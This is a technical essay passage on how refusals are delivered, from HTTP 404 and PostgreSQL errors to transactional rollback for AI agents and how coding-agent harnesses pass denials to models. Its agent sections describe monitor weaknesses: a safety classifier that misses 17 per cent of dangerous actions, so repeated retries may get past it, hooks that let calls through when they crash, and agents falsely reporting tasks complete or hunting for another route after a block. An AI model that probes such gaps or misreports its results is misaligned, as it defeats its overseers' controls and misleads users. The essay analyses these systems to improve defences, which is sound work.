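The standard also lets a server hide a forbidden resource by answering 404, Not Found, which means that the server either found nothing or "is not willing to disclose" that something exists. A 404 for a forbidden page is therefore formally true, whereas ENOSYS is false when a filter returns it for a call that the kernel supports. But few people who see "Not Found" in a browser have read the definition, and most will conclude that the page doesn't exist.

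An earlier version of the HTTP standard let a server answer 403 if it didn't want to reveal that a page was missing. In 1997, Nielsen sent the standard's working group replacement wording that let a server answer 404 if it didn't want to give the reason for a refusal. Either code can conceal whether a page exists, as long as the server uses it for both forbidden and missing pages.

Concealing a resource makes sense when its name is confidential. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the name of a private repository could reveal an unannounced product. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains that programs without proper authentication get a 404 ("not found") error for private resources "to avoid confirming the existence of private repositories". This way, someone guessing names can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

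Developers who are allowed to use a repository can get the same 404. Possible causes include an expired access token, a missing permission, a token for the wrong owner and a stray slash at the end of the address. GitHub also returns 404 when a program uses a method that the address doesn't support. HTTP has a separate code for that mistake, 405, which comes with a list of the methods that would work. GitHub's documentation offers a long checklist, sorted by type of token.

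*Feature Request*, a post on GitHub's community forum, describes a developer's confusion at getting a 404 ("not found") error when trying to start an automated job, even though the address was correct. The access token turned out to be malformed. The developer asked GitHub to return 401, the code for missing or invalid credentials, because it would have pointed to the problem.

Hiding a resource also has technical drawbacks. The HTTP standard lets browsers cache a 404 by default, but not a 403, so a repository can still seem to be missing for a while after its owner has granted access. Returning a 404 doesn't guarantee secrecy either, because a server that checks permission only after finding the repository may take measurably longer to refuse a request for one that exists.

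GitHub gives more detail in other cases. If one of its newer types of token lacks a permission, the program may get the error "Resource not accessible by personal access token". The response can also include a header listing the permissions the address requires, such as `contents=read`. GitHub already documents these requirements publicly, so the header helps honest developers without giving attackers new information.

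(GitHub's use of 403 has a complication of its own. A program that sends too many requests may get a 403 too, and in that case it should wait and try again. To tell this from a real prohibition, it has to read the headers or the message.)

JFrog, which makes software for storing and distributing programs, lets the administrator decide whether to hide that a resource exists. According to JFrog's *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources*, the software by default asks anonymous visitors to log in and answers 403 if a logged-in user lacks access. An administrator can switch to 404 for everything or only for particular repositories. That seems sensible, since the administrator is more likely than JFrog to know whether the repositories' names are sensitive. Databases can similarly hide individual rows by leaving them out of the results.

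### Deciding how much to explain

A firewall has little information about an unknown sender beyond an address, which may be forged, so it has a poor basis for giving some senders more detail than others. A web service or a company's file store can usually identify the person making a request, so it can give an employee a full explanation and a stranger none.

Withholding an explanation can also weaken security. Xu and colleagues (2017) found that system administrators often resolved access-denied errors by granting too much access, and that many of these misconfigurations came from trial and error. Xu and colleagues name a lack of adequate feedback as a fundamental cause, because administrators who don't know exactly which rule blocked a request can't make a precise change. The developers who disabled seccomp to get their containers working had much the same problem.

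*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell, 2004) proposes a way to decide how much a refusal should reveal. It pays particular attention to permissions that depend on changing circumstances, such as the time of day or the temperature of a room. A user may lose access for no visible reason and not know how to get it back. But a full explanation could reveal a policy that its owner wants to keep confidential. The proposed system, Know, advises users on how to get access, within limits set by a meta-policy, which specifies who may learn what about the access policy.

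Know represents access rules as ordered binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "allow" or "deny", and every route through it takes the questions in the same order. Suppose the company replaces its allow-list with a more flexible rule. Users under internal investigation can't upload anything. Everyone else can upload to the storage server at any time, and to other hosts during office hours if a manager has approved the file. The diagram would be:

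```
Is the user under investigation?
    yes: deny
    no:  Is the destination the storage server?
             yes: allow
             no:  Has a manager approved the file?
                      no:  deny
                      yes: Is it within office hours?
                               yes: allow
                               no:  deny
```

Every route that ends in "allow" is a possible piece of advice. To choose between them, Know uses cost functions, which put a number on how hard it would be to satisfy the conditions. Say that a new destination costs 1, waiting for office hours costs 3 and getting a manager's approval costs 5. For a user who isn't under investigation and tries to send an unapproved report to the file-sharing host, the costs would be:

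| Route to "allow" | Needed at 2 p.m. | Cost | Needed at 9 p.m. | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to the storage server | New destination | 1 | New destination | 1 |
| Upload to the file-sharing host | Approval | 5 | Approval and a wait | 8 |

The lowest-cost advice is to use the storage server. That may not help if the report is for a client who can't access the company's network, so the costs have to reflect the user's goal. If they do, the system would suggest asking a manager.

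The meta-policy then rules out advice that would disclose too much. It might let employees learn about the approval rule but let contractors learn only about the storage server. It would keep the question about investigations from the people under investigation. *KNOW Why your access was denied* (2004), the version for a computer security conference, describes the aim as balancing usability with the protection of policies.

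The investigation rule shows how hard that balance can be to strike. A user under investigation can be allowed through only if the answer to the first question changes, and the system mustn't mention that question. If it advises the user to try the storage server, the user will do so, get another refusal and suspect a hidden rule. If it gives no advice, the missing explanation is a clue, just as silence from a closed port reveals a firewall. To hide the investigation, the company would have to leave some ordinary refusals unexplained too, giving less help to users who have done nothing wrong.

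## Databases: transaction aborts, refused statements and hidden rows

Unlike a seccomp filter or a firewall, a database can also undo what a program did before the forbidden operation. If the program is allowed to see only some of the rows it requests, the database can return just those rows without indicating that it left any out.

### A transfer that fails halfway

Suppose a program moves 100 euros from Ana's checking account to her savings account. The bank keeps checking and savings accounts in separate tables in PostgreSQL, an open-source database. The program connects as a database user that may read both tables but change only `checking`. In the session below, the indented lines are PostgreSQL's replies.

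```
BEGIN;
UPDATE checking SET balance = balance - 100 WHERE owner = 'Ana';
    UPDATE 1
UPDATE savings SET balance = balance + 100 WHERE owner = 'Ana';
    ERROR 42501: permission denied for table savings
SELECT balance FROM checking WHERE owner = 'Ana';
    ERROR 25P02: current transaction is aborted,
                 commands ignored until end of transaction block
COMMIT;
    ROLLBACK
```

`BEGIN` opens the transaction, and "UPDATE 1" means one row changed. The second update fails with SQLSTATE 42501, "insufficient privilege". An SQLSTATE is a five-character code that comes with every error, so programs can identify the error without interpreting the wording. The first two characters give the error's general class.

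From then on, PostgreSQL refuses every ordinary command, even a harmless read of a table the program is allowed to use. The *errcodes appendix* lists this error as `in_failed_sql_transaction`. When the program tries to commit, PostgreSQL rolls the transaction back instead, and Ana's 100 euros are in her checking account again. Other users never saw the money missing, because PostgreSQL hides uncommitted changes from other sessions.

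PostgreSQL reports the rollback with the word `ROLLBACK`, not an error. A program that ignored the earlier errors and checks only whether `COMMIT` failed may therefore treat the transfer as complete.

Oracle and MySQL normally undo only the refused statement and keep the transaction open. If a program then commits without checking for the error, Ana loses 100 euros. PostgreSQL's rule protects her for much the same reason that OpenBSD kills programs: many of them don't check for errors. But the rule also means that one unimportant refusal can cancel a lot of good work.

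A savepoint limits that loss. It marks a position inside the transaction to which the program can return after an error:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE checking SET balance = balance - 100 WHERE owner = 'Ana';
SAVEPOINT before_credit;
UPDATE savings SET balance = balance + 100 WHERE owner = 'Ana';
    ERROR 42501: permission denied for table savings
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT before_credit;
INSERT INTO pending_credits VALUES ('Ana', 100);
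COMMIT;
    COMMIT
```

The debit remains, and a clerk with the right to change `savings` can complete the transfer later. But if the programmer forgets the `INSERT`, the money disappears, as in the carelessly written Oracle program. Savepoints are safer around optional steps. For example, the program that uploads the weekly report could set one before it writes to the upload log. If the database refused that write, the program would lose the log entry but keep an hour of other changes.

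### Which refusals to retry

SQLSTATE codes separate the same three situations as errno: a forbidden operation, a missing feature and a temporary failure.

| Code | Name | Typical cause | Does a retry help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42501 | Insufficient privilege | The account lacks a right | No, unless someone grants it |
| 42883 | Undefined function | The function doesn't exist, or its name is misspelt | No, unless someone fixes it |
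| 40001 | Serialization failure | Another transaction interfered | Yes |
| 40P01 | Deadlock detected | Two transactions wait for each other | Usually |
| 23505 | Unique violation | A value that must be unique already exists | Sometimes |
| 25P02 | In failed transaction | An earlier error | Only after a rollback, and it depends on the earlier error |

Yugabyte's *Transaction error codes in YSQL*, from the manual of a PostgreSQL-compatible database, advises that retrying errors of class 42 "will likely have no effect" until someone fixes the cause. Retrying will probably work after a deadlock. If one program transfers money from Ana to Ben while another transfers it from Ben to Ana, each may lock the row that the other needs next. The database then cancels one transfer so that the other can finish, and the cancelled one can be retried a moment later.

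A serialization failure takes more explaining. Suppose the bank lets Ana overdraw one account as long as the two together don't fall below zero. She has 100 euros in each, and two programs try to withdraw 150 at the same time:

| Step | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads both balances: 200 in total | |
| 2 | | Reads both balances: 200 in total |
| 3 | Takes 150 from checking | |
| 4 | | Takes 150 from savings |
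| 5 | Commits | |
| 6 | | Tries to commit and gets error 40001 |

Two withdrawals that would each be fine alone would together leave Ana 100 euros below zero. PostgreSQL's strictest setting, serializable, requires the outcome to match what would happen if the transactions ran one after the other, in some order. No order allows both withdrawals, so PostgreSQL aborts one of the transactions.

If program B repeated only its last statement, it would withdraw the money based on an outdated total. If it starts again from the beginning, it reads a total of 50 and declines the withdrawal. PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* therefore tells programmers to retry the complete transaction, "including all logic that decides which SQL to issue". PostgreSQL has no automatic retry because that logic is in the program, where the database can't rerun it. The manual also warns that a transaction may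 need many attempts on a busy system.

A unique violation may or may not be worth retrying. If a program added one to the highest customer number, but another program had just taken the result, the first program should look up the highest number again and retry. If a user typed in a number that someone already has, retrying with the same number will keep failing.

### When the reply to COMMIT is lost

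According to a draft documentation patch on Hackorum, a site that carries PostgreSQL developers' discussions, a transaction that fails with error 40001 or 40P01 "has definitely rolled back". If the connection drops after the program sends `COMMIT`, however, the program can't determine whether the command never arrived or the database carried it out and the reply got lost. It may then move 200 euros if it repeats the transfer, or none if it gives up.

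The usual remedy is to give each transfer a unique number before the first attempt and store it in the database in the same transaction as the transfer. If the program isn't sure what happened, it reconnects and runs the transfer again with the same number. If the first attempt succeeded, the second fails with a unique violation, which confirms that the transfer already went through. If the first is still in progress, PostgreSQL makes the second wait until the first commits or aborts.

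Web services call such a number an idempotency key, and many services don't accept one. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how language-model agents cope. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and social media, and gave nine models tasks such as announcing a release or charging customers. Each task asked for every action to happen exactly once. The simulator then disrupted one request per run. Six of the nine models were frontier models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and these six repeated actions that had already succeeded, or were about to, at very different rates:

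| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| Carried out, but the service reported a fault | Server error | 8% |
| Carried out 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| Delivered twice by the network | Success | 74% |

The models did well in the first case because they looked for the result before trying again. The same approach failed in the third case because the original request was still on its way, so the search found nothing. Agents that could look up the result did worse overall than agents that couldn't. When a service offered no way to check, the frontier models asked a human operator in 87 per cent of the affected runs, and duplicates were less than half as common.

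Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the third case. Suppose a request times out. In one scenario it never takes effect, and in another it takes effect after a long delay. Until then, every check gives the same result in both scenarios. An agent that eventually completes the task in the first scenario must resend the request, so it will also resend it in the second, where the original takes effect later.

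Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking achieved exactly-once success in 84 per cent of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes per run. When every service accepted keys, agents reached 92 per cent in less than a minute. They attached the keys without being told to, though a few left the key off their first attempt or changed it for the second.

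These rates don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use, because Li caused the faults on purpose and runs without a fault produced no duplicates. More worryingly, in 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent told the user that the task was complete.

### Rows that disappear from the answer

A database administrator can restrict access to single rows as well as whole tables. PostgreSQL calls this row-level security. Suppose a bank keeps all its accounts in one table, and a clerk at the North branch may use only that branch's rows:

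```
CREATE POLICY own_branch ON accounts TO north_clerk
    USING (branch = 'North')
    WITH CHECK (branch = 'North');
```

The `USING` condition applies to existing rows. PostgreSQL hides rows that fail it from the user, typically without an error, according to Arch Linux's copy of the PostgreSQL manual page *CREATE POLICY*. The `WITH CHECK` condition applies to rows the clerk tries to write. If the clerk tries to add an account for the South branch, PostgreSQL refuses with error 42501.

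So forbidden reads fail silently and forbidden writes fail with an error, except that updates to hidden rows also fail silently. If the clerk tries to change an existing South account, the `USING` condition hides the row from the update and PostgreSQL returns "UPDATE 0", as it would for an account number that doesn't exist.

Silent filtering does the most damage when a program calculates something from the rows. The table holds five accounts:

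| Account | Branch | Balance | Visible to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | North | 200 | Yes |
| 102 | North | 400 | Yes |
| 103 | North | 300 | Yes |
| 104 | South | 2,000 | No |
| 105 | South | 2,100 | No |

The average balance across all accounts is 1,000, but if the clerk's program queries that average, PostgreSQL returns 300. Nothing in the reply marks it as partial, and counting the rows doesn't reveal the gap, because the count also includes only the 3 visible rows. A language model writing the weekly report from this result would have no indication of a gap to mention, and may make up an explanation for the low figure.

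Like GitHub's 404, the filtering is meant to hide the existence of the other rows, but it doesn't hide it completely. If account numbers must be unique and the clerk tries to open a North account with number 104, the database reports a unique violation, which reveals that the number is already taken.

### Answer part of the question, or refuse it

Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues named two ways to handle such queries in *Extending Query Rewriting Techniques for Fine-Grained Access Control* (2004). In the Truman model, the database rewrites each query so that it covers only the rows the user may see. The name comes from the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero takes the television set he lives on for the real world. In the non-Truman model, the database runs the query unchanged if the user's permitted data is enough to answer it as written, and otherwise rejects it.

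The non-Truman test can allow a query even when the answer depends on hidden rows. Permission takes the form of views, which are stored queries whose results the user may see. If the bank lets every clerk see the average balance of the whole bank, then a clerk may ask for that average directly from the `accounts` table. No procedure can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they always give the same answer, so a practical test will reject some queries that it could have allowed.

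PostgreSQL follows the Truman model by default and silently filters rows, but turning off its `row_security` setting makes a query fail if a row-level policy would otherwise apply to it. CedarDB's *Policies (Row Level Security)*, the manual of a PostgreSQL-compatible database, gives the error message as "query would be affected by row-level security policy for table". The error lets the program detect that a policy would have applied, but doesn't identify the hidden rows.

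| What the North clerk asks for | Truman model | Non-Truman model | PostgreSQL with `row_security` off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all accounts | 300 | Rejected | Error |
| Average of North accounts | 300 | 300 | Error |
| Average of all accounts, if the bank lets clerks see it | 300 | 1,000 | Error |

The setting is cruder than the non-Truman model, as the second row shows. The clerk can see every North account, so the answer would have been complete, but PostgreSQL checks only whether a policy applies, not whether the policy would change the result.

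Its main use is in backups. The PostgreSQL documentation, in a copy at the Technical University of Munich, warns that it "could be disastrous" if row security silently left rows out of a backup. The backup program `pg_dump` therefore turns the setting off by default. An administrator would rather have a backup fail than discover it is incomplete after losing the original.

Despite what its name suggests, turning `row_security` off is meant to produce an error, not bypass the policy. It once let table owners bypass policies that applied to them, but Lane fixed this before the release of version 9.5 and restated the intention in *Adjust behavior of row_security GUC to match the docs*. Any user may change the setting for their own session because it can't reveal anything that the policy hides.

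### Sagas: undoing steps that have already taken effect

A rollback works because nobody outside the transaction has seen its changes. To keep those changes hidden, the database may have to make other users wait, which is acceptable for a transfer that takes milliseconds but not for a process that takes a week. And if the process involves two banks, neither bank's database can roll back changes made in the other's.

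Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an alternative in *Sagas* (1987). The programmer splits the long transaction into short ones, T1 to Tn, each of which commits immediately. For every step except the last, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, which reverses its effect. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

```
T1, T2, ..., Tn                    if every step succeeds
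T1, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1       if step j+1 fails
```

In a transfer between two banks, T1 takes 100 euros from Ana's account at one bank and T2 deposits them at the other. If the other bank refuses T2, C1 returns the money to Ana's account but doesn't erase the withdrawal. Her statement shows both entries, and if her rent was due before the refund, the payment may have bounced.

Compensating transactions also need permission. A program that may debit an account but not credit it can start this saga but can't reverse the debit. Someone has to check those rights before T1 runs.

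### Transactions for language-model agents

An agent that uses a shell, a calendar and a payment service has no database transaction around its work. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the timing of a fault matters without one. It tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on simulated office tasks, using software that simply repeated a failed call up to three times. Of the runs that would have succeeded without a fault, 78 per cent still succeeded when the fault came before the call changed anything, but only 21 per cent did when the change took effect and the reply was lost.

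On four tasks where a change took several calls, a fault partway through reduced success to zero. Idempotency keys didn't help, because each key protects a single call and the fault left a group of calls half-finished. Checking the state before retrying raised success to 26 per cent, but all the successes came from one task. In the others, the software couldn't see the half-finished work or couldn't repair it. Because there were only four tasks and the retry rule was fixed, the results measure the rule more than the models, but they show the failure that transactions exist to prevent.

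*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out together. The system records each step's inputs, outputs and dependencies, and uses them to compensate for earlier steps after a failure. A language model works out what the compensations should be. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this because the model may pick the wrong reversing operation or give it the wrong inputs. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud systems, has a dedicated undo agent instead. According to *POLAR* (2026), that agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them if the repair has made things worse.

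No compensating action can recall a sent email, so *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the system can reverse them. For example, an agent booking a holiday might reserve a flight, a hotel and a car, then email a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them. It holds the email, reports it to the agent as queued, and sends it only when the whole booking commits. If the flight can't be booked, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

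To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues ran a workflow that ended in an email or similar message and cancelled it for five different reasons, 100 times each. They counted how often the message went out anyway:

| Method | Messages sent despite cancellation, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
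| Atomix, with the message wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |

All the methods delivered every message that should have gone out. Two older techniques also scored zero, but needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the person who labels the tools. Atomix has less of an advantage when no messages are involved. In a customer-service benchmark where 30 per cent of calls failed, it completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, against 16 for checkpoint replay and at most two for the other methods.

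If a task ends with two irreversible actions, Atomix has to release one before the other. If the second fails permanently, the first has already happened, and Atomix can only report the partial result.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, put an agent's whole task in a transaction, mainly to catch violations that no single step reveals. In the upload example, it would work like this:

1. The agent reads customer data and writes the report. Cordon saves the report in a shadow copy of the workspace, which the agent sees as if it were real.
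2. The agent uploads the report. Cordon puts the upload in an outbox and doesn't send it.
3. Cordon records that the report came from the customer data and that the upload contains the report.
4. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks these connections against the policy, along with the destination.
5. If the check succeeds, Cordon moves the report to the real workspace and releases the upload. Otherwise it discards both, or asks a person.

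Chen and colleagues wrote 45 workflows in which an agent would do something forbidden, such as sending out a summary of a secret or deleting files in bulk. Without protection, the forbidden action went through in all 45. Simplified versions of nine existing kinds of defence, each tested on five of the workflows, stopped 14 violations, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, so the result is little evidence of how well it would stop other kinds of attack.

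The rollback results are easier to trust because they don't depend on judging what counts as a violation. In 15 trials, a script made unwanted changes to a workspace, tried to undo them, and checked whether work could continue. Cordon succeeded every time, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds. Restoring the files with the version-control tool Git failed every time, because Git doesn't remove files it isn't tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 trials but didn't restore changed file permissions.

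Cordon made little difference to ordinary work. Scores were 90 against 87.5 per cent on one benchmark subset and 100 per cent either way on another. On the 45 risky workflows, approving every action raised the average time from 26 to 31 seconds. Rejecting every action lowered it to 24 seconds because the agent stopped sooner.

### What a rollback leaves behind

All these systems lose control of an action once it has left them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several and concludes that none removes the need to deal with effects already released to outside services. For example, an agent that uploads the report to the file-sharing host can delete it a second later, but someone may have downloaded it by then. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore does not count a restored local file as proof that a disclosure has been undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime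 Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for any action that has no compensating action.

The model's context survives a rollback too. Cordon replaces the function that runs tools but leaves the model's own loop unchanged, so after an abort the agent continues with everything it has read and done still in its context. That includes the customer data, the failed attempt, and an earlier message that the report was saved. The rollback removed the report, but the model may well try to attach it to an email. It may also look for another way to reach the file-sharing host.

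PostgreSQL's advice to rerun all the logic suggests also returning the model's context to its state before the transaction. This removes the outdated messages, but also any trace of the refusal, so the model may trigger the same refusal again. It may also make different tool calls on the rerun. Agents restored to a checkpoint did this in experiments reported in *ACRFence* (2026), and software that detects duplicates by comparing calls missed the repeated actions. A payment made before the restore could then go out a second time with a slightly different description. ACRFence keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the context and has a second language model compare each new call with it, to decide whether the agent is repeating an old action or deliberately starting a new one.

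## How agent software delivers a denial to the model

The harness writes only some of the refusals that reach a model, because a tool call has to pass other checks too.

Suppose the agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it proposes a shell command that uploads the report to the file-sharing host with `curl`, a common transfer program. An administrator or user can attach hooks to Claude Code, which are checks that run at fixed points in a session. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, the call then goes like this:

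1. Claude Code compares the tool and its arguments with each hook's filter and starts the hooks that match.
2. Each hook reads the proposed call and can allow it, deny it, have Claude Code ask the user, or defer it. If hooks disagree, the strictest answer wins, as it does with stacked seccomp filters.
3. If a hook denies the call, Claude Code skips the command and gives the model the hook's reason.
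4. Otherwise the permission rules apply, and the call may run, wait for the user or go to an automatic reviewer.
5. If nothing has objected, `curl` starts. The kernel, a firewall or a proxy (a server that forwards web requests) may still stop it. When it exits, the model gets a line with the exit code, followed by the program's output.

The same forbidden upload can therefore produce very different text:

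| What stops the upload | What the model typically reads |
|---|---|
| A hook | The hook's own message, such as "Uploads may go only to the storage server" |
| A seccomp filter that refuses network sockets | "Exit code 6" and "Could not resolve host" |
| A firewall that drops packets | "Command timed out after 2m 0s" |
| A proxy with an allow-list | "Exit code 56" and "CONNECT tunnel failed, response 403" |

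Only the hook's message mentions a policy. The seccomp error is the most misleading. `curl` needs a socket to look up the host's address, so it fails before it tries to connect and reports "Could not resolve host". A model that reads this may well check the spelling or try a different host. When the packets are dropped, a two-minute limit on commands ends the attempt about ten seconds before Linux would report its own timeout. The proxy at least returns a 403, but for encrypted requests `curl` discards any explanation sent with it.

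An administrator can fix some of this with a hook that runs after a tool fails and adds text to the model's context. For example, the hook could add that the machine allows uploads only to the storage server, regardless of what `curl` printed.

### Claude Code's rules, hooks and automatic mode

Claude Code's permission modes differ in what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a deny rule blocks a call in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all prompts. When Claude Code runs unattended in that mode, it denies the few calls that would still need a prompt.

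When a hook blocks a tool call, the model receives the reason. If the hook blocks the call by exiting with code 2, the model also receives the hook's command, because Claude Code puts the command in front of the error. When a hook blocks a message that the user typed, the reason goes to the user instead, and the model receives nothing to indicate that there was a message.

A hook doesn't block the call if it exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, or if it crashes, times out or has a mistyped script path. In all these cases the call normally continues to the remaining permission checks. Seccomp by default blocks a call whose supervisor has gone, but a Claude Code administrator must set `onFailure` to "block" to get similar behaviour.

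In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews risky calls in place of the user. Anthropic added the mode because users were approving 93 per cent of prompts anyway, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a call. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.

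The session continues until the model has been blocked three times in a row or twenty times in total. Claude Code then stops the model and asks the user how to proceed. If no user is present, it ends the process.

False alarms alone will rarely reach these limits. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff, so an agent doing only harmless things would collect twenty blocks in about 5,000 reviewed calls. Three in a row most likely means the agent keeps trying something the classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly. The classifier also missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, so every retry is another chance to get past it, whereas a seccomp kill allows only one attempt.

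Auto mode also separates a prohibition from a temporary failure, as operating systems do with EPERM and EAGAIN. When the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the call. According to Anthropic, the rejection message then includes an instruction either to retry later or to move on. After an ordinary block, an administrator's hook can add a message that the model may try again. The hook doesn't reverse the denial, so the model has to make a new call.

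Claude Code triggers one event when a tool fails and another when auto mode denies a call. Neither occurs when a deny rule, a hook or the user blocks a call, so an administrator who logs only these two events will miss those refusals.

### Codex and the Model Context Protocol

Codex leaves more of the decision to the operating system. It runs a shell command in a sandbox, and if the sandbox blocks the upload, the command fails with an ordinary error. Depending on the approval setting, Codex may ask the user whether to rerun the command outside the sandbox, or leave the model to handle the failure.

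This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the kernel returns its error number to `curl`, not to the harness, which has to infer from the exit code and the printed text that its own sandbox caused the failure. Second, when the user approves a rerun, the whole command runs again without the sandbox's limits, not just the step that failed. If a script posts an announcement and then fails to upload a report, rerunning it may post the announcement twice.

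The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools on other servers. A server can report a failure as a normal tool result, with an error flag (`isError`) and an explanation in the text. It can also return a protocol error, which means the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that doesn't exist. Tool results are meant for the model, while protocol errors go to the client software, which may not pass them on. A server that refuses an upload on policy grounds should therefore use a tool result, or the reason may never reach the model.

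The flag is only a yes or a no, so the text has to specify whether a call was forbidden, unavailable or temporarily failing. The flag's effect depends on what the tool is for. If an upload tool returns the flag to Claude Code, the upload has failed. But if an administrator uses an MCP tool as a hook to check uploads, and that tool returns the flag, Claude Code treats the check as broken and lets the call continue.

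### Sapien: showing the agent the rule it broke

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the agent far more information than any of these products. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy for the task, using only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. Nothing the agent reads later can alter the rules, except where the user has explicitly asked it to follow instructions from another source, such as a to-do list. The policy specifies which tool calls may follow one another and which arguments they may have. For the weekly report it might be:

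```
read_report . upload(host=PREDICATE(is_storage))

def is_storage(host):
    return host == "storage.example"
```

The dot means "and then", and the predicate is Python code that accepts or rejects an argument. Sapien puts the policy and this code into the agent's context. If the agent still tries the file-sharing host, Sapien refuses and returns a message with the argument's name, the predicate it failed and the predicate's code. The model can then read the permitted server from the rule.

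This also shows the whole policy to an agent that an attacker may have taken over. In their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and gave an attacking model the policy so that it could search for a permitted way to do harm. Even though the attacker could read them, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office tasks, and 62 to 85 per cent on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and over 600 tools.

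How well agents recovered from a denial depended on the task. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked 233 calls over 108 tasks, and the agent resolved 84 per cent of the blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 denied calls were followed by a permitted one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Most of those denials blocked an action that the task required, such as changing a payment, so the agent had no other way to complete it. The tests didn't include the same denials without the explanation, so they don't measure how much the explanation helped.

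Some of the denials came from mistakes in the policy. One rule expected a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". In such a case, the agent gets an accurate explanation of a wrong rule. Sapien sends denials to the agent rather than the user to spare the user the work, but only the user could have said that the rule was wrong.

A simpler system in the same tests gave the agent a fixed list of permitted tools. On the short tasks, agents saw the list in their instructions and almost never tried an unlisted tool. On the long tasks, an agent that believed it needed a missing tool kept retrying until it reached a limit of 200.

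### NOMOS: a confirmation that works only once

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a company's written policy into fixed rules before any agent runs. A gate then checks each tool call without using a language model, relying only on facts from tool results and the user's messages. It ignores, for example, an agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer.

When the gate blocks a payment to an unknown recipient, its message includes the rule number, the condition the payment must meet, and the sentence "This call was not executed." That sentence prevents the uncertainty that led to duplicates in Li's experiments.

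One of the gate's rules says that the agent must list the details of a booking and get an explicit yes before it makes any change. In a simulated airline conversation, the rule had an awkward result:

1. The user confirmed a booking.
2. The agent called the booking tool, which rejected the call because of a data-format error.
3. The agent tried again without telling the user.
4. The gate blocked the second call, because the first had used up the confirmation.
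5. The agent apologised to the user for "a system restriction" and passed the conversation to a human colleague.

A denial that repeats the rule can leave out the fact the agent needs. Here, the rule requires a confirmation, which the user had already given, and doesn't specify that a failed attempt uses up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the user to confirm again.

Yu and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that an agent retrying on its own can drift far from what the user approved. That argument is good when the agent changes the booking between attempts, or when nobody knows whether the first attempt went through, but it is weaker here because the tool had rejected the data and booked nothing. The rule also interferes with ordinary use. When Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over recorded conversations that had ended well, one tool would have had five of its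 six calls refused, mainly because the confirmations had already been used.

The gate cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline's policy from 66 per cent to under 3 per cent, without reducing the number of tasks completed. But on a messaging benchmark, where the agent had to contact people and open links that it found while reading, the rules blocked most of its legitimate work along with the attacks.

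Here is how all these refusals answer the opening section's five questions:

| Refusal | Does the operation take effect? | Does the agent keep running? | What does the model learn? | Who else learns of it? | What happens to earlier work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook | No | Yes | The hook's reason | Whoever reads the transcript | Stays |
| Claude Code auto mode | No | Yes, up to a limit | The reason, and not to work around it | The user, at the limit | Stays |
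| Codex sandbox | Only if the user approves a rerun | Yes, perhaps after a pause | What the command printed | The user, if Codex asks | Stays, including the command's first steps |
| MCP tool error | No, if the server checks first | Yes | The server's text | The server's operator | Stays |
| MCP protocol error | No | Usually | Whatever the client passes on | The client software | Stays |
| Sapien | No | Yes | The argument, the predicate and its code | Nobody, by design | Stays |
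| NOMOS | No | Yes | The rule and its wording | Readers of the gate's log | Stays |

### Reading a reply instead of matching a code

A model reads the whole reply, not just the error code. If a denial names the storage server, the model can switch to that server even though nobody wrote code for that case. A sentence of explanation is therefore far more useful to an agent than to `curl`.

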